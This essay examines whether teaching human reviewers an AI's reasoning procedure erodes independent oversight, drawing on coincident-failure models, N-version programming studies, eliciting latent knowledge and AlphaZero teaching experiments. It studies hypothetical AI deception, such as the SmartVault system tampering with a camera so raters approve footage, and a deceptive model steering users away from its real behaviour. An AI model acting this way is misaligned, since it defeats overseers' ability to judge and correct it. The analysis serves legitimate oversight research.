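# Does teaching human overseers an AI's reasoning procedure destroy independent oversight?

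## What independent oversight means, and three ways of teaching overseers

Human oversight of AI means that people, called overseers or reviewers, check what an AI system produces and can reject or correct it. They might read AI-written code before it goes into a product, or re-examine a medical scan that software has already marked. Many of them learn something about how the AI reaches its answers, through formal training or months of working with it. That knowledge may help them find the AI's mistakes, but it may also lead them to make the same mistakes, and then their review would catch fewer errors than it appears to.

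Suppose a software firm uses an AI to write most of its code and has taught a human reviewer how the AI decides that a piece of code is safe. For example, when a web page sends text to a database, the AI looks for a function that removes anything the database could run as a command. If it finds one, it treats the code as safe. The AI's reasoning procedure consists of the cues it uses, the weight it gives each cue, and the steps it takes.

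Because the reviewer knows the procedure, they can go straight to the cleaning function, where they notice that the AI has applied it to the wrong text. A colleague without the training might have got lost in the file. In another case, the function is in the right place, but a later line decodes the text and restores the dangerous characters. The AI approved this code because the function was there, and the reviewer approves it for the same reason. A colleague who knew nothing about the AI's procedure and tested the page by typing in hostile text would have caught the error.

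### What a second check is for

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) start with an everyday example, asking a colleague to check a long calculation. If the two answers agree, confidence goes up, because the colleague would probably have made different mistakes. Repeating the calculation oneself is less reassuring, because whatever caused the first mistake may well cause it again.

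So the value of a second checker depends on which errors that person catches, not only on how many they catch on average. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula that shows how widely an auditor's value can vary. Suppose a system and its auditor each miss one fault in ten. One fault in a hundred gets past both if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if they always miss the same faults, which is the same as having no auditor. The main concern is therefore joint failure, where the AI errs on a case and the reviewer misses the error.

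### Two meanings of "independent"

In most professions, an independent checker has a different boss and a different source of money from the people being checked. Most of the current American argument about AI oversight concerns this organisational independence. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A month earlier, there was a dispute over the government's own AI standards centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Both stories are about who can put pressure on the checker, which matters because a review doesn't help if the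 reviewer sees an error and keeps quiet.

Statistical independence is a different property, which a reviewer has when they are no more likely to miss an error because the AI made it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that this property belongs to a pair, so the same reviewer can be independent of one AI but not of another. Organisational separation doesn't guarantee it. Two firms with separate managers and budgets may license the same AI model, one to write software and the other to test it. Ghanem points out that they meet the usual standard for independence but have the same blind spots. An auditor from an outside firm could likewise share a developer's blind spots if they learned to judge code on the developer's own training course.

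Engineers recognized part of this problem long ago. In a review of software checking for the Space Shuttle, the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* lists managerial, financial, and technical independence. Technical independence means that checkers must form their own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers, and should use their own tools where they can, in case a shared tool hides an error. But the same passage also calls for checkers who already know the system or have the background to learn it quickly. The dispute about teaching overseers is largely about how far a person can know a system well without learning to see it as its makers do.

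Some of a human reviewer's errors overlap with an AI's even before anyone teaches the reviewer anything. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a human who redoes a check as having no component in common with the AI, but they allow that the two can still miss the same difficult cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing the overlap between clinicians' errors and AI errors, cites an example from breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI.

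### Three kinds of teaching

"Teaching overseers how the AI reasons" can mean quite different things, and people who argue about it are sometimes arguing about different courses.

*Learning about* the AI means finding out where it fails. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a study of code changes that AI agents proposed as security fixes, found that a small group of weaknesses appeared most often, including text-matching patterns that run very slowly, inputs that a program treats as commands, and file requests that reach outside the intended folder. A reviewer with that list can check for those weaknesses more carefully without knowing why the AI produces them.

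*Learning to follow* the AI means learning to trace its steps from the case to the judgment. The code reviewer who can say "it passed this because it found the cleaning function" has learned to follow, whether or not they think that is a good enough reason to pass the code.

*Learning to use* the AI's procedure means adopting it as one's own way of judging. Professional Go players, for example, have changed how they play since AlphaGo, the program that beat the best of them, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that their play improved. Some researchers even grade AI systems by this kind of transfer. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a standard that a system meets only if people do a task better after learning from it than after studying examples on their own. Neither case involves oversight, though. A Go player wants to win and has no duty to notice the program's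 mistakes.

European law leans towards the first two kinds. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the rule on human oversight in the European Union's AI Act, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. None of these duties requires an overseer to judge cases the way the system does. The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

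The dispute is sharpest over learning to use the AI's procedure, because this replaces the reviewer's own way of judging. The milder kinds of teaching also carry risk. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. They expected readers to change as they got to know the tool, either growing complacent about its prompts or getting better at spotting its failures.

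### The arithmetic of joint failure

All of this can be put into one formula. For any way of working, each case has its own probability of failure, and the list of those probabilities across cases is called a difficulty function. The AI has one (how likely it is to err on this case) and so does the reviewer (how likely they are to miss the error if it is there). Then, over all cases:

**joint failure = (AI error rate × reviewer miss rate) + covariance of the two across cases**

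The product is what one would expect if the AI and the reviewer failed independently, and the covariance corrects it. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the AI also tend to be hard for the reviewer, negative when they tend to be easy for the reviewer, and zero when there is no such pattern. Ghanem applies the formula to an AI that writes software and whoever verifies it. Strigini and colleagues had already applied it to a reader and a machine each looking for signs of cancer. Both took it from older work on why separately written programs fail together.

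Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, with these made-up rates:

| Cases | AI errs | Reviewer would miss the error | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard half | 18% | 50% | 9.0% |
| All cases | 10% | 30% | 4.6% |

The AI and the reviewer both fail in 4.6% of cases, about half again as many as the 3.0% predicted by multiplying their average failure rates of 10% and 30%. The extra 1.6 points are the covariance between the two rates. On hard cases, the AI's error rate is 8 points above its average and the reviewer's miss rate is 20 points above its average. On easy cases, both are below average by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.08 × 0.20, or 0.016. In a thousand cases, the AI makes 100 errors, 90 of them on hard cases, where the reviewer is weakest. The reviewer misses 45 of those 90 and one of the ten errors on easy cases, for a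 total of 46.

The reviewer in this example need not have copied the AI or had any contact with it. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish independence on each case from independence across all cases. Two checkers can be independent on every case, in the sense that one's failure has no effect on the other's, and still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent across all cases, because a failure by one is a sign that the case was hard.

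Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio gives a single number for comparing reviewers. It is the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by their miss rate on comparable errors planted independently of the AI. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio above 1 means the reviewer and the AI fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. The reviewer in the table misses 46 of the AI's 100 errors. If the planted errors fall evenly on easy and hard cases, the reviewer misses 30% of them, and the ratio is 46% / 30%, or about 1.5.

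The ratio depends heavily on what "comparable" means. Suppose nine in ten planted errors fell on hard cases, as the AI's own errors do. The reviewer would then miss 46% of both kinds of error, and the ratio would be 1. If the planted errors were instead spread evenly across easy and hard cases, the ratio would count difficulty shared by the AI and the reviewer as a loss of independence. Matching the errors for difficulty leaves only what is specific to the AI's errors, such as a persuasive explanation that comes with them or a habit of checking that the reviewer picked up from the AI. A study of how a training course changed reviewers should use the same planted errors before and after the course.

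Even then, the cause can be hard to identify. Strigini and colleagues give invented but realistic figures for difficult X-rays: the reader misses the cancer 40% of the time when the software has marked the right feature, and 90% of the time when it hasn't. This gap could appear because the reader relies heavily on the software. But the researchers warn that it could also appear with a reader who ignored the software, if the "difficult" group mixes somewhat hard X-rays, on which reader and software both usually succeed, with very hard ones, on which both usually fail.

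A low ratio also doesn't guarantee a good reviewer. A reviewer who tosses a coin for every case misses half of the AI's errors and half of anybody else's, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the independence is perfect. But joint failure is 5.0%, worse than the 4.6% of the reviewer in the table, and the coin-tossing reviewer also rejects half of the AI's correct work.

The covariance can also be negative. If the reviewer instead misses 50% of errors on easy cases and 10% on hard ones, the average miss rate is still 30%, but joint failure drops to 1.4%. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed in theory that using different methods makes simultaneous failure less likely. Littlewood and colleagues later found something similar among human checkers, using an experiment in which computer science students took the same basic course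 in railway signalling. Half then learned to find faults by reading code and half by running tests. Each group worked on two programs with eight planted faults apiece.

In the second program, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and only 28% of the testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that one reader and one tester together would miss 17.9% of that program's faults, compared with 21.7% if their misses were independent and 25.3% for two readers. In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, so the pair did slightly worse than with independent misses, though still better than two readers. The participants were students, there were only sixteen faults, and the two groups differed in their work as well as their training, so the result can't be applied directly to people who check an AI. It does show that two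 groups with the same grounding can miss quite different faults.

People who think about AI oversight draw three conclusions from this. Some hold that overseers must learn the AI's reasoning, since nobody can properly check work they cannot follow. Others argue that people who adopt a method also adopt its failures, so the teaching removes the independence that made a second check worth having. A third group thinks a person can understand one method and still judge by another. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether people who learn from an AI keep its errors, how far human and AI errors overlap to begin with, and whether anyone can follow a line of reasoning closely, day after day, without starting to use it. Some of it is about how much independence is worth giving up for a reviewer who catches more errors overall. With any such teaching, it is also uncertain whether the reasoning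 overseers learn is the reasoning the AI actually uses.

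## The case for teaching overseers how the AI reasons

A reviewer who sees only an AI's finished work can mistake a bad answer for a good one, because the two can look exactly alike. People who want overseers to learn the AI's reasoning start from this problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with the SmartVault, an imaginary building where an AI operates a large array of machinery to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the security camera will show for each sequence of actions it could take, then looks for a sequence whose footage people would rate highly and carries it out.

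Some of these sequences stop the thief. Others let the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The footage looks the same in every case, so people give it the same rating. But the AI predicted that footage correctly, and it could hardly have done so unless its calculations included the swap or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say that the AI "knows" what happened in this sense. The overseer needs that information and can't get it by watching the video more carefully.

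Christiano and colleagues think that adding independent checks, such as more cameras that perhaps watch each other, is a sensible precaution. But they don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools all the cameras at once. Human reviewers have the same weakness. Ten people who all lack the relevant fact will all approve the footage, even if they work independently.

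It also helps to know how a plan came about. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, and an attacker picks number 9. An observer who happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90 checks those, finds nothing, and concludes the camera is sound. If the attacker explained the plan, the observer could look in the right place. The code reviewer who went straight to the cleaning function had this kind of advantage.

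The argument is strongest where the overseer has no good way to test the result directly. In the SmartVault, people have only the camera, but a code reviewer can often run the program, as the untrained colleague did.

### The informed oversight problem

Christiano had earlier called the general difficulty the *informed oversight problem*. When developers train an AI by reward, an overseer scores its actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. If the overseer can't recognise some kind of bad action, training will encourage that action whenever it looks good. So the overseer has to know whatever the AI knows that is relevant to judging the action.

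In an early example, an AI rewarded for original pictures could plagiarise an obscure one, and the overseer would have to search all existing art to find the source. A later example, from computer security, shows why seeing everything the AI sees is not enough. An overseer can watch every bit that crosses a network and still not recognise an attack if they don't understand what the bits do.

A reference entry on the problem of *informed oversight* says that the overseer's score for an AI's action should be a good estimate of the action's true value, given everything the AI knows. One attempted solution is to let the overseer see the AI's thought processes along with the action. But this works only if the overseer understands something about the AI's "mental architecture", so someone has to teach them about it.

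The usual objection to rejecting every action the overseer doesn't understand is that this would rule out too many useful ones. Some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an AI may have learned that they work from more data than any overseer could read. A developer who refused all such actions would fall behind others who allowed them. The overseer could instead approve the kinds of actions that seem to have turned out well in the past, but those actions may have caused problems that nobody noticed.

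The overseer needs to know the facts that the AI relies on, but doesn't have to reconstruct every calculation. For example, linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably contains no facts that its user lacks, though few users would want to do the sums by hand. In much of this literature, the overseer also has AI assistants, so one person doesn't have to know everything the AI knows without help.

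### Giving people what the model has learned

Christiano and colleagues consider the simpler option of asking the AI. They imagine adding a part to the SmartVault system, called a reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates the AI's own model of events into human terms. The other predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. They disagree only when something would fool a person, which is when the question matters. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the reporter that imitates people scores better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

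People could become harder to fool by studying, running experiments and discussing ideas with AI assistants until they understood the world as well as the AI did. Christiano and colleagues doubt that people could always keep up with the AI this way. Developers train models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. This may find useful patterns with much less computation than any process that has to make sense to people. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

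*Imitative generalisation* is a proposal for closing that gap. Christiano devised it, and Beth Barnes explained a simplified version in 2021 using the example of sorting photographs of dogs by breed. Every husky in the labelled photographs happens to be standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. A neural network might learn that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. That rule fits all the labelled photographs but fails for huskies on grass.

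The method searches for a set of instructions, z, that gets the highest total on two counts:

**score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photograph, z)**

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions. The second adds up how much probability people following those instructions would give to the correct label for each labelled photograph. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is white in the lower half of the picture" do equally well on the second term, but people find the rule about wolves far more plausible, so it scores higher overall. People then use that rule to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their labels. Since people can't rate every candidate, other models learn to predict their ratings during the search.

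This is learning to use a procedure, because people label photographs by rules that a machine search has found for them. But they judge the rules before adopting them, and a rule they find absurd loses points however well it fits. That protects them against the snow rule, though it would not protect them against a false rule that sounded sensible and fitted the data. Critics have also pointed out that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even fairly simple statements. Defenders answer that no better standard is available than the judgment of a person with good AI help.

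Imitative generalisation has one clear advantage over asking an AI to explain itself, because its instructions have to work when people use them to make predictions. An AI's explanation can be persuasive but have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. The instructions are hard to write down, though, because text that captured everything a large network had learned might be impossibly long. Barnes considered using a network with notes on what each part detects, but a note could be wrong. For example, if someone labelled the snow detector "husky", the network would still sort the training photographs correctly. Barnes called the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

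### Adopting the model's way of predicting

Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to the SmartVault in a strategy called "have humans adopt the optimal Bayes net". A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room, with arrows showing which depend on which, and probabilities for each. They assume, for the sake of argument, that both the AI and the person reason with a Bayes net.

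A search program considers changes to the person's net, and a model estimates how well a person with AI assistants would predict the video after adopting each one. The program picks the change with the best estimate, and the person adopts it. The person then operates the SmartVault and uses this better understanding to answer questions about what happened, including in cases they couldn't have understood before. The reporter then trains on those answers.

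The report offers its own counterexample, which it calls "ontology mismatch". An ontology here is the set of things a way of thinking recognises, such as diamonds, robbers and rooms. Christiano and colleagues hope the search would add to what people already understand, perhaps by teaching them how transistors behave, without changing their idea of a diamond. But in the worst case the best net "may simply throw away all of those familiar nodes". The person would then predict the video extremely well but have no way to tell whether the diamond was still there.

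In this counterexample, the person has taken on the AI's way of predicting so completely that they no longer have the concepts they would have used to object. This could happen even if every prediction were correct, so the problem doesn't depend on copied mistakes. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people could still examine the new net directly and look for the part that corresponds to the diamond, and that the right match might be obvious once they saw it. But the researchers can't yet say how to recognise it in general, and they admit that this brings them "back to square one".

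The method had to work in every conceivable case, so a single conceivable failure was enough to rule it out. An overseer learning how an AI reviews code is unlikely to forget what a database is. A milder risk is more believable, in which a reviewer might start checking whether the cleaning function is present, because the AI checks for it, and gradually stop asking whether an attacker could get in.

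### Models that teach their users

More recently, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) proposed having the model teach users about itself, in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They note that most interpretability research, which tries to explain how AI models work, treats the model as an object to open up and inspect, but large language models can also hold a conversation. In *agentic interpretability*, the model keeps track of what the user knows and where they are confused. It offers explanations without waiting for the right question, and the user learns what to expect of it.

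The reason for teaching overseers how an AI reasons is similar to the worry behind informed oversight. Kim and colleagues fear that human understanding will fall further behind the models, and they want people to learn concepts that only the models now have. A good teacher sets problems slightly beyond what a pupil can do alone, and a model with enough information about its user could do the same through puzzles and follow-up questions.

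Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the teaching worked by asking the user to predict what the model will do. In one of their examples, a model teaches someone that it rates flowery answers highly, and the person then guesses which new answers it will rate as good. A high score shows that the person has learned to predict the model's ratings, but not whether they have also come to like flowery answers. Where the model's verdict isn't available, Kim and colleagues would measure performance on a task instead, for example by a chess player's rating. A pupil usually improves on that kind of test by using what they have learned.

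The paper describes the method as "less suitable for high-stakes safety situations with potentially deceptive models", since a conversation may never touch on the behaviour that matters and a deceptive model could steer the user away from it. This is a serious limit on its use for oversight, because the SmartVault was such a case. The paper also says that models often don't know why they do well or badly, which raises the separate question of whether the reasoning a model teaches is the reasoning it uses.

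One proposal would give overseers a way to check what the AI teaches them. As researchers altered the model's internal workings, for example by switching off a component, they would ask it to explain what changed. A model that was hiding something would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers could see for themselves.

*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that also relies on evidence from inside a model. Users upload a model and ask questions about it in ordinary language. The assistant passes each question to a specialised analysis tool and returns interactive visualisations with a guided explanation. Users therefore don't have to rely on the model's own account of itself, but a second language model helps explain the results and could make mistakes.

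*Agentic-imodels* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers have spent decades designing models for people to read, and proposes designing some for AI agents to read instead. An overseer who relied on those agents would learn about the AI's reasoning second-hand.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

All these proposals assume that people can learn something from an AI that no person could have taught them. Some experimental evidence from chess supports this. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

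Before it moves, AlphaZero works through many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the chosen continuation with worse ones that it had considered. For each position along the way, they recorded the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, and then they searched for a vector, v, that separated the good line from the bad one:

**v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step**

Here z⁺ stands for the network's numbers in the chosen line and z⁻ for those in the worse line. The condition means that some feature, v, is at least as strong throughout the plan AlphaZero preferred as in the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many vectors can satisfy this condition, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero and the concept simpler. They used positions in which two versions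 of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, hoping to find ideas the program had learned late.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the full program in positions involving the concept. They trained this weaker version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they could not reconstruct them better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. Out of every thousand candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both stages.

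Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the lessons. Each got a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each of three stages. They first tried to find the best move unaided. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without a name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

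| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows why these ideas are hard to judge. A grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first sent it further forward, where a pawn could attack it, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour seems to waste a move, but it drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king's position, which let White later give up the queen and still come out ahead. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. An overseer who saw only the bishop's first move would have had good reason to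 mark it as an error.

The gains are encouraging, but Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players and no untaught group for comparison. The players may have improved because the later puzzles were easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves. They also learned from examples, without anyone explaining the concept in words. Some of their comments show that they worked out good reasons for AlphaZero's moves, but the scores measure only whether they found the moves.

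The most important limitation for oversight is that the researchers counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer to each puzzle. If that move was a mistake, players gained a point for copying it and got nothing for finding a better one. The scores therefore can't show whether the grandmasters learned any of AlphaZero's errors along with its ideas. AlphaZero is much stronger than they are, so its errors were probably rare in these puzzles, but it does have weaknesses. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, cites evidence that small, deliberately chosen changes may mislead it.

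Testing whether players copy AlphaZero's errors would require different puzzles. Some would contain bad moves that AlphaZero recommends, and others equally tempting bad moves from another source. Researchers could then compare the players' coincident-failure ratio before and after the lesson.

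## The case against: people who share a method share its failures

Opponents of teaching overseers the AI's procedure would expect that ratio to rise. A reviewer who has adopted the procedure relies on the same cues as the AI and goes wrong in the same cases. The reviewer may also feel surer of a wrong answer because the AI agrees.

The main evidence for this view comes from software engineering, where people have argued since the 1970s about whether separate workers make separate mistakes.

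### Several programs for one job

In N-version programming, N separate teams each write a program from the same specification of what it must do. All the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the answer most of them give. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

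Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention several systems that already used multi-version programming. The Airbus A310 had two programs for moving the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red when their outputs differed.

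Some advocates also wanted to test programs by running two of them on many inputs and treating an answer as correct whenever both gave it, so that nobody had to work out the right answers. An organisation that treats an AI's work as sound once a reviewer agrees with it makes much the same assumption.

Knight and Leveson doubted that assumption. They thought people working on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work alone.

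### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

To find out, they had nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, but let them choose their own methods and consult any books.

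Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of 241 yes-or-no answers wrong.

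Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, exactly three failed on 343, and eight failed on two.

Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how many joint failures to expect if the programs failed independently. They compared this with the actual number using a standard statistic:

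**z = (K − μ) / √(μ(1 − μ/n))**

Here K is the number of inputs with a joint failure, μ is the number expected under independence, and n is the number of inputs. They would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for any z above 2.33, and they got 100.51. K was 1,255 and n was a million, so μ was about 126, and joint failures were about ten times as common as they would be if failures were independent. A recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives a μ of 127.

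In the published counts, when one program failed on an input, another program picked at random also failed on it about 1.8% of the time, roughly 26 times the 0.07% failure rate across all inputs. But the second program was right about 98% of the time when the first was wrong, so the programs were far from being copies of each other.

In the researchers' first analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, which suggests that the faults didn't come from habits that students at one university had picked up from the same teachers.

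### Slips and misunderstandings

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. They describe four examples, two of which were slips. In one program, a student forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory. In another, a student typed the wrong index and combined one point's horizontal position with another's vertical position. Students made indexing slips in several programs, but the researchers didn't count them as shared faults.

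The two shared faults were misunderstandings. Four students compared angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic. But the programs compared numbers to a limited precision, and the cosine hardly changes when an angle is close to 0 or 180 degrees. To four decimal places, for instance, angles of 0.1 and 0.5 degrees both have a cosine of 1.0000. This mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times.

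The other misunderstanding concerned how to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if the other two lie on the same side and 180 if they lie on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

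The cosine mistake caused far less overlap, making two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs. People can evidently share a misunderstanding and still fail mostly on different cases, because the rest of their work differs.

Four examples can't establish a rule, but Knight and Leveson suggest a reason for the pattern. Compilers and ordinary testing may catch most random slips, leaving the misconceptions that many people share. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a similar result from an experiment with reactor-shutdown software. Specification problems caused only 12 of the 104 faults the researchers found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. All the teams worked from the same specification, so those faults were especially likely to recur across their programs.

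### The dispute over the experiment

Advocates of N-version programming attacked the result for years. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the technique's inventors, and his former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson had used a classroom exercise with no proper development method, that the testing was inadequate, and that the program was too small to allow much variety. Avizienis argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before anyone accepted the programs.

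In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that the programs in their own experiment failed less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. Experience didn't seem to prevent shared failures either. One Irvine participant had done more than ten years of professional scientific programming, but their program's failures still coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student who had done none.

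They cited an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They found this plausible because people who write tests are likely to overlook the same cases as programmers. They also said that the critics had counted faults without checking whether programs failed on the same inputs. A NASA group that included one of the critics did check, using programs from a more controlled process, and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

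Bishop reports another project with experienced programmers and good quality control, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote software for a nuclear reactor. Comparing the programs revealed no design faults. The seven faults found all came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification, and two of them appeared in two of the three programs. Skill and care had removed mistakes in the programmers' own reasoning but couldn't make up for a flaw in the specification they had all read.

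The argument about development methods comes closest in this literature to the question of teaching a procedure. Knight and Leveson's students worked from a short specification that let them choose the algorithm. The UCLA programmers, who were writing flight-control software, worked from a 64-page specification that set out the basic operations exactly. Knight and Leveson complained that the UCLA designs were "for all practical purposes, identical". Avizienis had himself warned that instructions about how to do the work make variety less likely.

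Yet Bishop counts only two shared specification faults among the 93 faults in the UCLA experiment. If the prescribed algorithms were correct, following them closely would have helped the programmers avoid faults, because a shared method spreads errors only where the method is wrong. The published UCLA work doesn't show whether the programs failed independently, so we can't tell from it how much a prescribed method adds to joint failure.

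Some of the overlap in the original experiment may have had nothing to do with how the students thought. Many of the launch conditions are true if any one of several groups of radar points qualifies. If a program wrongly rejects one group but another qualifies, the answer is still "true". The mistake changes the answer only on inputs where no other group qualifies. Because all the programs receive the same inputs, unrelated mistakes in two programs can cause failures on the same ones.

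Bishop calls this error masking and gives a formula for the simplest case. If P₀ is the share of inputs for which the correct answer is "false", joint failures will be about 1/P₀ times as common as predicted for independent programs. If that share is one in twenty, the programs will fail together about twenty times as often as predicted, even though the mistakes inside them are independent. Bishop thinks the launch problem may be close to a worst case. But programs also failed together in experiments where little masking was possible. In a NASA experiment with twenty inertial-guidance programs, a vote of three still failed about a quarter as often as a single program.

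### Why separate workers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain mathematically why keeping people apart doesn't make their failures independent. They consider a large pool of programmers who could all do the same job. The pool's difficulty function, d(x), is the share of those programmers whose programs would fail on input x.

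Now pick two programmers at random and keep them apart. On input x, each program fails with probability d(x). The choice of one programmer has no effect on the choice of the other, so the probability that both fail is d(x) × d(x). Averaging over all inputs gives:

**P(both fail) = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d**

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of the mean failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So whenever some cases are harder than others, two people from the same pool will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

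The formula is a special case of the one for an AI and a reviewer. When both have the same difficulty function, the covariance is the variance of that function.

The effect can be small or ruinous. In each of these invented pools, the average person fails on 10% of cases:

| How failures are spread | Variance of d | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One person in ten fails on every case | 0 | 1% |
| One in five fails on half the cases, and nobody fails on the rest | 0.01 | 2% |
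| Everyone fails on one case in ten, and nobody fails on the rest | 0.09 | 10% |

When failures follow the pattern in the bottom row, a second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed. Opponents of teaching fear that training will push reviewers towards this pattern. Suppose a course taught programmers to recognise a straight line only by an angle of zero. Before the course, a few of them would forget the 180-degree case, and afterwards all of them would miss it. If the course also eliminated all their other mistakes, the average failure rate might fall a long way, but a second graduate would catch none of the first one's errors.

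Adding reviewers may not help much either. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical pool in which an average program fails on two of every 10,000 inputs. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen in this pool. On any input that more than half the pool gets wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. A panel of reviewers from the same course would have this problem with any case that the course had taught most of them to misjudge.

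These are averages over a whole pool, and a particular pair may have no failures in common. They also assume that both people come from the same pool, an assumption that Littlewood and Miller's theory drops. Their theory is the basis for forced diversity, the practice of requiring different methods.

### Different mistakes on the same inputs

Different methods don't always lead to different failures, though. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures of the 27 programs to the faults that caused them. Some students had made equivalent logical errors. Other errors seemed unrelated, but the programs still failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

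The shared failures puzzled Knight and Leveson, because the faults were sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. They eventually decided that the connection was what the programs had to compute for a given input, not the particular lines that were wrong. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of a solution.

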